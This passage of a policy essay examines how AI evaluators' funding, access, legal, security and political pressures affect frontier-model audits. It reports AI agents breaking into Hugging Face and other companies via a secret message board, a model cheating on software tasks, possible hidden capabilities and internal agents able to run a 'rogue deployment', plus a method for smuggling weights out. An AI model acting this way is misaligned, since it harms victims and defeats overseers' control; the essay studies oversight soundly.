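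Narrower claims would be easier to check. Models are also easier to re-test than factories in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and its settings, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. Another team could repeat a sample of tests on that copy to confirm that the auditor ran them as described. This would require giving a second organisation privileged access, but re-checking only a random fifth of the tests, on the developer's premises, would limit the extra risk.

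Honest AI audits might also have less effect than honest pollution audits. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the study. If nobody can impose a comparable penalty on an AI developer, better audits will provide better information but won't necessarily make models safer.

### Profiting from confidential access at PwC and KPMG

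An auditor or adviser can also make money from what it learns. From 2013, the Australian Treasury consulted Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting firm PwC, about new laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. Collins signed confidentiality agreements but shared the government's plans with colleagues, who used them to sell companies ways around one of the laws. PwC reportedly earned about A$2.5 million in fees from the first round of this work.

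Tax officials noticed suspicious schemes in 2016, soon after the law took effect, but the public didn't learn about the leak until January 2023. Because of the scandal, PwC Australia then lost its chief executive and sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

PwC was advising the government in this case, not auditing it, but an AI evaluator could face the same temptation. An evaluator that sees how one developer protects its models could sell the idea to another developer as consulting. One that helps a government write safety rules could sell companies early advice on meeting them. The agreements Collins signed didn't prevent the leak, and PwC could profit from it because other parts of the firm had clients who wanted the information. An evaluator that sold only evaluations would have fewer ways to profit from what it learned.

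At KPMG, another large accounting firm, the leak went in the other direction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that oversees auditors, inspects a sample of each big firm's audits. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential material with him, including a list of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Contacts still at the PCAOB, one of whom was hoping for a job at KPMG, supplied later lists.

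KPMG partners used the lists to review the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner who had received the information reported what was happening. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million for the scheme and for staff cheating on training exams.

An AI developer would gain in the same way from knowing an evaluator's test questions in advance, and it could learn them without paying a bribe. If it hired someone who wrote the questions, that person might reveal them unintentionally.

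### How METR and Apollo Research are funded

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing developers' money. It also turns down donations from employees of leading AI companies. Donors provide nearly all its funding, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering.

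Free credits from an AI company can be worth a lot. In July and August 2026, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits.

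Credits are a much weaker incentive than a fee of the same size, because METR couldn't keep them as profit. It used them to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts of OpenAI's models misbehaving. Credits for METR's general research are closer to a subsidy, because without them METR would have to spend its own money or do less research.

METR's need for a good relationship with OpenAI was probably a bigger influence. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general account of the investigation's scope and terms, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR said in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

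METR made a similar admission about its earlier report on four developers, saying it offered companies a "silent exit option" because it needed good relationships. Judging by the name, a company could drop out without the public hearing about it. If so, readers of such a report can't tell whether a missing company never joined or left because it disliked the findings.

METR's Hugging Face report was unflattering to OpenAI, however. METR found that about 1,200 AI agents had used an unauthorised message board and that around 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Staying on good terms with OpenAI therefore got METR better evidence but also made it more careful about what it wrote. An outsider can't tell which effect was larger. METR deserves credit for disclosing the problem,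 but its footnote is good evidence that refusing fees doesn't remove it.

Donations can also create indirect ties to AI companies. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. There is no sign that this has influenced METR, and Tallinn was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed. But it is hard to find money in this field with no connection to the companies.

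Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. It argues that evaluators deserve proper pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the findings, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't help evaluate it.

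These rules guard against bribes better than against the hope of repeat business. They bar fees that depend on this year's findings, but an auditor's chance of being rehired next year might still depend on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors avoid relying heavily on any one client, and note that other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with four leading AI companies as equal clients would exceed either limit, with 25% of its fees coming from each, unless it also found plenty of work elsewhere.

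### Irregular's investors and customers

Irregular, whose open internet connection let several developers' models attack real companies, is a commercial business. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that it was earning millions of dollars a year. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Sequoia put $30 million into the first round and invested again in a second round of about $50 million a few weeks later. Irregular's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as users of Irregular's service.

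The investment has mixed effects on Irregular's independence. With $80 million in funding, it could afford to lose a customer. But venture capitalists expect rapid growth, and much of that growth would have to come from the few companies whose models it tests. Sequoia also invests in OpenAI, an Irregular customer, so it profits if OpenAI does well.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* praises Irregular for designing defences and creating compliance standards, as well as for finding ways to misuse models. Irregular may therefore one day have to judge whether its own defences work. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting for this reason. Many of Gujarat's auditors had the same conflict because they also worked as environmental consultants, and consulting jobs paid more on average than audits.

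None of this shows that money influenced Irregular's results. Irregular published its account of the break-ins only after its customers had spoken publicly. A company that needed to please its customers would do that, but a nonprofit might have done the same, and confidentiality terms may have required the wait.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Funding can also damage trust in a test even when nobody has proved that it changed the result. In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, very difficult maths problems for AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models.

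Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that Epoch AI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI withheld some solutions so it could check for cheating.

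The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

Keeping OpenAI's funding secret did more harm than the funding itself. If Epoch AI had announced it from the start, the mathematicians could have taken it into account when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have treated OpenAI's score with caution. Disclosure wouldn't have solved the problem of access, though, because others have to trust a developer that holds the answers not to use them, whoever paid for the test.

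### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor. A regulator could run a central fund, as in Gujarat, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Insurers or large business customers could hire the auditors. They don't recommend any one of these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Having insurers pay for audits is attractive because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This incentive works best for ordinary losses. An insurer can't pay out more than it has, so it would have little financial reason to measure the chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. It could also exclude AI from its policies. A levy is better suited to these extreme risks because it doesn't require anyone to profit from covering them.

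But none of these arrangements would give auditors a right of access. METR already takes no fees from developers, and it still has to consider whether they will give it access again. A central fund would fix this more serious problem only if the body running it could also choose the auditor and decide what the auditor is entitled to see.

### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, says that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. Some people move into businesses that serve developers. Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 with two colleagues to start Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies.

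Evaluators benefit from hiring people who have trained models at a large developer, because these people know which internal documents to ask for and can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. The KPMG scandal began when an inspector went to work for a firm he had helped to inspect.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, but admit that long ones could leave too few experts to do the work. They suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could do a specific technical job on an audit without leading it. This seems a sensible compromise, but it does less about auditors who move to developers, because an auditor thinking about a future job may already be softening their findings.

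Owning shares creates a more direct conflict of interest. Many AI experts own shares in a former employer, and those who leave a private company may not be able to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Apollo Research has a stricter rule, which excludes anyone with a financial interest.

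### Betting on unreleased models

Evaluators often know before the public does when a model will be released and how capable it is. A dishonest employee could use this knowledge to trade shares in Alphabet or Meta, or to bet in prediction markets on questions such as which company will have the best model next month. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists such forecasting among the easy mistakes staff should watch out for.

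METR has warned of the risk, but there appears to be no public case of an AI evaluator's employee trading on inside knowledge of a model. There has been a case at a developer, as Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. A bet by an evaluator could easily go unnoticed, especially on a market where people trade under pseudonyms.

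The profit might do little harm to anyone except the person on the other side of the bet. It would be more serious if the bet affected the audit. For example, an evaluator who had bet that a model would be released by June would have a reason to pass it in May.

METR gives unreleased models code names such as "playful-panda" and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes. This reduces the number of people who could place an informed bet, but the researchers who still could are the ones who know the most. A ban on betting on AI and on trading developers' shares would cover those researchers too, and would put very little burden on honest staff.

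### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Many auditors would reply that leniency is too risky, because their business depends on trust and one bad report could cost them more than any client is worth. Brundage and colleagues agree that an auditor's reputation depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this idea on the audit firms in Gujarat. They had enough data to measure the accuracy of 17 firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen appeared to under-report pollution, seven of them by more than chance could easily explain. A few firms were accurate, though, and the head of the regulator said that his staff knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

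An audit firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate auditors' clients also faced about a fifth fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired trustworthy auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants hired lenient ones.

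Reputation therefore kept a few honest firms in business without making the rest of the market honest. The same could happen in AI. A careful developer would gain from inviting a demanding auditor such as METR, while a careless one could choose a more lenient auditor or none. The public would then learn more about careful developers than about careless ones.

A market with only a few auditors might do better, because each has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but doubt that it is enough, given recent American history. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen lost its reputation and was effectively out of business within a year, but investors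 had already lost their money.

An auditor's reputation also suffers only if somebody finds out about its mistakes. Enron's bankruptcy exposed Andersen, and the engineering colleges exposed Gujarat's auditors. An AI auditor that underestimates a rare danger might be wrong for years before anything happens, and developers' redactions make it harder for outsiders to check its reasoning. Developers can judge an auditor's work much better than the public can, so an auditor may benefit more from seeming easy to work with to developers than from seeming hard to fool to the public.

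Even after a scandal, clients may have no other auditor to switch to. Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms, and KPMG is still one of them despite the stolen inspection lists. Developers and governments might likewise keep using an AI auditor they no longer fully trusted.

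## Legal, security and political risks borne by evaluators

Besides reputational damage, evaluators risk being sued or hacked, the company they are testing could cut them off, and politicians could attack their motives. Criminals have attacked at least one AI evaluator, and developers have restricted many audits, but there appears to be no public case of anyone suing an evaluator over its work.

### Testing with and without permission

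An evaluator's legal risk depends heavily on whether the developer invited the test. Independent researchers often work through ordinary customer accounts, and AI companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards. Adversarial testing does this, so a researcher may break a contract just by doing the work. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a US government report, also warns of copyright claims, which could arise if a researcher copied training data to examine it.

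American hacking law poses less of a risk to evaluators than it used to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he had permission to use. The Supreme Court ruled that this didn't violate the main federal hacking law, which prohibits entering off-limits parts of a computer but doesn't cover using permitted parts for a bad reason. By the same logic, a researcher who asks a model forbidden questions through their own account probably isn't violating that law, though they may still have broken their contract. As NTIA notes, the ruling has not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

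Evaluators' fears of legal action are based on what the law might allow, not on a record of lawsuits. But closing a researcher's account is an easier way for a developer to stop an unwelcome test than suing.

Invited evaluators have permission to test, but they usually sign a confidentiality agreement and could face a legal claim if they disclose too much. These limits extend to casual conversation. METR tells its staff not to say, outside official communications, that no lab has a model close to being able to do a particular task. They also shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination what it does have. The public therefore hears less from some of the people who know most about unreleased models.

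### Who would answer for the break-ins of 2026

A criminal case over the Irregular or AISI incidents seems unlikely, because American and British hacking offences generally require someone to have gained access intentionally or knowingly, and neither organisation wanted its models to break into real companies. A victim would have a better chance with a negligence claim, which requires proof that a failure to take reasonable care caused harm.

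Irregular would be an obvious defendant because it ran the test network, but it could argue that its clients shared the blame. Anthropic's July report, which Willison (2026) quotes, attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner." A later post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment." Both descriptions can be true, but the second puts the fault on Irregular's side. How the two companies would split any damages depends on their contract, which isn't public.

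It would be easier to argue that AISI was careless, because it opened the connection on purpose, days after OpenAI's disclosure. But AISI found no lasting damage, so the case on harm would be weaker and a victim might have little to claim for. AISI is also part of the British government and could afford to pay, whereas one large judgment could bankrupt a small evaluator.

Evaluators whose tests go wrong from now on may find it harder to defend themselves. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. An evaluator that leaves a connection open today can no longer say, as Irregular could in January, that nothing like this has happened before.

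So far, the known claims and inquiries have gone to developers:

- OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.
- In November, four advocacy groups brought a case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order and names no evaluator as a defendant.
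- In Congress, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic. A follow-up letter from Casar's office asks, among other things, whether anyone had warned the company that such an incident could happen.

Plaintiffs have reason to pursue developers first, since developers built the models and have far more money. An evaluator could still be called as a witness, or a developer could try to recover its losses from the evaluator. A court order that changed how developers test their models would also affect evaluators through their contracts with developers.

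An evaluator could also be sued for wrongly calling a model safe, as accountants are when they approve false accounts. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over what it told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, not over the danger of the product itself. Nobody has sued an evaluator on these grounds, and most evaluators hedge their conclusions heavily. But if a developer quotes a reassuring sentence from an evaluation in its marketing, people could argue that they relied on it.

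### The attacks on METR

The evidence for security risks is better, mainly because METR (2026) published a detailed account of two incidents.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server. An AI had written much of the software, and a flaw silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker, who METR suspects was scanning newly registered websites for such mistakes, asked one of the agents for its key to the developer's models, and the agent handed it over. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run about $600,000 worth of queries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this was the commercial value of free credits, not a direct loss to METR.

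The stolen key worked only on public models, so the theft exposed no secrets. The slow response is more worrying. METR was used to huge volumes of queries and strange error messages, which made the theft harder to notice, and the free credits had no spending limit. METR eventually recognised the problem and told the developer, whose own monitoring evidently hadn't stopped the thief.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated.

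Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished test data open to queries through its public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR had taken the site down during the attack and put it back up a few days later without noticing the flaw.

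METR had a SOC 2 Type I certification by February, which means an outside firm had checked the design of its security controls. But the March theft took place on a personal server that those controls didn't cover. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time engineer.

None of this shows that a state has attacked an AI evaluator, and no such attack appears to be public. The risk is still plausible because some evaluators hold material from several developers, and a capable spy would leave fewer traces than the thief who spent $600,000. Evaluators would struggle to keep such an attacker out. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but the money has to pay for all of its research as well as its security.

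Other evaluators have not published similar accounts. They may have had no incidents, missed the ones they had, or chosen not to disclose them. METR shared its account with several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. An evaluator that depends on those companies' trust takes a risk by admitting to a breach.

### Vetting and device controls

The people who test models must also follow security measures. METR checks their backgrounds and references, then trains them with mock questioning to see whether they reveal confidential information. They can use most of its systems only from approved devices, which run only approved programs. METR also monitors logins, sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and records security lapses and near misses.

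These controls are reasonable, but they slow people down and may tempt them to work elsewhere. METR tries to limit this by applying the tightest rules only to sensitive work. The researcher whose server was hacked had no access to sensitive material, so the theft did little damage. After discovering the theft, METR revoked the researcher's access and wiped their laptop.

There is no good evidence on how many people these demands deter. They probably matter most to part-time academics, who may not want an employer's software on their computer or limits on what they can say about their own subject.

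### Short tests and restricted reports

A developer can influence an evaluator without suing it, by offering less time, fewer questions or less freedom to publish, or by not inviting it back. METR's work in 2026 provides several examples.

| Subject of METR's report | What METR could use | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers' internal models, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact their own information or withdraw, but not approve the report |
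| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Model access and some internal information | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of model access, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of model access, plus other evidence | Anthropic could review and edit it |
| AI research at Anthropic, October | Much more internal information | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

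Ten business days is half the time the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and supplemented this with its own tests. The scope was also narrow, as METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and did not try to assess whether the model was aligned or whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety thresholds.

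The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows why control over publication matters. METR (2026) tried to measure how many hours of human work a software task could require before the model's success rate fell to half. But the model cheated often. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted it as success, so METR didn't trust either number. It based its reassuring conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

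OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions if they depended on OpenAI's non-public information. METR says they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of the check. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight." If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had the most reason to block its conclusions, and METR would have had to rely on OpenAI's restraint.

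METR's report on four developers removed this veto, but METR's relationships with them still affected what it wrote. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out such claims is partly good practice, since a careful auditor shouldn't publish what it can't defend. But the lack of comparisons is a loss for regulators and customers, who would want to know which company was doing worst.

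Developers can also learn the questions by watching the tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asked developers to promise not to log an evaluator's work.

Evaluators risk losing access, but there is little evidence that developers have withdrawn it as a punishment. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported in 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. This shows how easily access can lapse, but it doesn't show that METR was being punished. METR has also criticised a developer without losing access. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published its original review and an updated one. By October,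 METR had a team inside the company.

### The dispute over effective altruism

In September, the choice of who should audit AI became a political fight. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom." Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics saw the attack as a distraction from public concern about AI. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives also thought evaluators were too close to the leading companies.

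METR received much of the criticism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing is a good answer to doubts about this investigation, but the investigator should probably stay out of any future investigation into OpenAI.

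Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares evaluators to what it calls the "censorship industry." Its main criticisms of METR are that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither criticism is evidence that METR's findings are wrong.

Other critics make the more relevant objection that evaluators have close ties to AI companies and to one another. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found similar connections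 across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. If a small group of friends and funders shares the same assumptions, five evaluators may provide less of a check than five independent ones would.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Evaluators can still keep people with close personal ties off particular audits.

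Evelyn Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), an October piece for the law and policy site Just Security, asks whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses lab funding, which helps it meet the financial requirement. Operational independence is harder because METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops and offices and needs Anthropic's continued permission to be there.

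Neely reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can require redactions only in predefined categories, though Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which should make it hard for Anthropic to hide a serious disagreement. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Gyges is right that this makes it very different from a bank supervisor, whom a bank can't dismiss.

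Government evaluators also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government evaluator that avoids depending on developers may instead depend on politicians who want a particular answer.

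### How these risks affect the quality of audits

Many of an evaluator's costs are fixed. A group of five academics needs legal advice and secure computers just as a much larger organisation does, but has less money to pay for them. Since the summer's break-ins, Anthropic has resumed outside cyber tests and imposed security requirements on the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Such requirements are sensible, but they favour organisations that already have security staff. If smaller groups drop out, the remaining evaluators may each be safer but more likely to share blind spots.

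Because evaluators depend on developers for access, the number of critical evaluators could also shrink if developers invite blunt ones back less often than tactful ones. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that needing good relationships hasn't stopped it from raising its larger objections.

Political attacks could bias evaluators' reports in either direction. An evaluator accused of spreading doom might play down a worrying result, and one accused of being too friendly with Anthropic might write a harsher report to prove its independence. Officials could also turn to companies with no links to effective altruism, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Their staff would come from outside that small social circle but may know less about risks such as scheming, and the companies may have commercial ties of their own.

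There is no public evidence that any evaluator has refused an audit or shut down because of these pressures, and METR grew rapidly during the year it faced most of them. But METR is a poor guide to how smaller groups will cope, because it has wealthy donors and a strong reputation, and developers would attract attention if they dropped it. A university lab that lost its access after a critical report might never get access again, and few people outside the field would notice.

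## Structured access: letting auditors test a model without holding it

Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so auditors have no copy to leak. Meta could have prevented the LLaMA leak this way. But structured access protects the audit less well than it protects the developer's secrets, because the developer also controls what the auditor can see and do.

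### From Shevlane to research interfaces

In 2022, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access as a compromise between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model secret. A developer would let people use the model without giving them its weights, restrict what they could do with it, and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to bypass the restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could query but not download, was an early example.

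An interface built for customers is too limited for much safety research. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager analysed published work and interviewed researchers to find out what access they needed. They found that a lack of access often held research back, and that the kind of access needed varied by field. They recommended special research interfaces that would give each project only the access it needed.

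That principle is harder to apply to an audit. A researcher usually knows in advance what an experiment requires, but an auditor looking for unknown problems may not know what the audit requires until halfway through.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving auditors more access when the stakes are higher. Auditors would get black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with much greater abilities, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results. This seems sensible, but somebody has to judge how big the change is before the audit starts, when only the developer knows the model.

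### An audit through a research interface

Suppose an outside team wants to know whether a new model hides its hacking ability during tests. The developer checks the team's backgrounds, and both sides sign a confidentiality agreement and rules for the test. Each tester then gets an account limited to one version of the model and the operations that tester needs. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction, which is common in other industries.

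The developer also has to decide which safeguards to turn off. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks interfered with the work, even though METR was only using a model to read the transcripts. OpenAI gave METR a version without those filters, which METR called crucial to its investigation.

The team first samples answers and reads the output scores. It can then fine-tune the model by uploading a few solved hacking problems. The developer's servers train a separate copy, which the team can query by name but never holds. If the copy's test results improve by far more than a few examples could teach, the original model was probably hiding an ability it already had.

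Reading activations is harder to do safely because it produces so much data. In the LLaMA version with a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, each token produces about 8 kilobytes of activations per layer, if each number takes up two bytes. For 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens, a single layer would produce

10,000 × 200 × 8 kilobytes = 16 gigabytes

The model's 7 billion weights would take up only about 14 gigabytes. A developer that protects its weights by capping how much data can leave its servers would therefore have to block this test or set the cap high enough for a thief to take the whole model.

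A better solution is to run the analysis on the developer's servers. The team submits a classifier, and the server trains it on the activations and sends back only its accuracy. This is close to the "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. However, someone could try to smuggle the weights out by submitting code that disguises them as results. The developer could accept only operations from a fixed list, but that would rule out tests it hadn't anticipated. It could instead review the auditor's code, which would be slower and would reveal the auditor's methods.

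The servers log what each account does during the audit, and the accounts switch off automatically when it ends. These limits make a stolen login less useful. A spending limit and an early expiry date would have made the key METR lost in March worth much less to the thief.

The developer should keep the tested model after the auditors' accounts expire. Charnock and colleagues point out that other researchers can repeat a test only if they can still use the same model after a newer one has replaced it.

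A research interface doesn't control what a model does with the tools an auditor gives it. If the auditor's simulated network is open to the internet, a model connected to it can attack real companies while its weights stay on the developer's servers. So structured access would not have prevented break-ins like those in Irregular's tests.

### Six days at OpenAI

Some material is too sensitive to send out, so auditors view it on site. Charnock and colleagues mention that other industries use document-reading rooms and escorts. Working on site also lets auditors test systems that have no outside interface. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

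METR's Hugging Face inquiry shows in unusual detail how on-site access works. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and the investigators arrived that evening for a planned two-day visit. The table shows what METR could and couldn't examine over its three visits.

| | Open to METR | Closed to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier use of message boards in training, from May; later attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
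| The agents' behaviour | What they did and why, how they cooperated, whether they hid it | Whether it fitted a wider pattern, whether they would do worse, how training caused it |
| OpenAI's conduct | Whether its test contributed to the behaviour | Its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | The research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Records | Message-board files, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Direct searches of OpenAI's systems |

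OpenAI explained its dates by saying that a model first gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal store of software packages on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the second date, but METR's terms didn't let it check the first.

The dates make sense for an inquiry into one attack but are much less suitable for judging how dangerous the models were, because they exclude the months when the habit of using secret message boards developed. OpenAI wasn't hiding the earlier message boards or the later attacks, since it had already described both at a security conference, but METR could not test that description.

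OpenAI also said it had blocked its own staff from accessing the research model. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't rerun the model to see what it would do in other situations.

The return visits greatly improved the investigation. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, found with a broader search for agents that had used the message board. METR learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had helped organise it. If the investigators had stopped after two days, their report would probably have contained that mistake and perhaps others.

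METR also depended on OpenAI for its tools. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR found no case of the model lying but couldn't rule it out. A rival company's model might have been more neutral, but OpenAI would have had to give it access to some of its most sensitive transcripts.

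### The pilot with four developers

METR's pilot of February and March 2026 was broader. METR tested the four developers' internal models and also learned how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, explains that METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control.

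METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have avoided detection indefinitely, according to a METR researcher's summary in Trajectory Labs' *Could Frontier Labs' Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?* The companies can't have welcomed the first finding, so their control over evidence evidently didn't stop METR from publishing bad news. But the finding covered four companies together, and a developer might fight harder over evidence that singled it out.

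### The September offers and the letter signed by Hinton

Amodei's and Altman's September offers of employee-level access did not specify most of the terms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, signed it, and it now has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

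Besides independence from the developer, the letter asks for:

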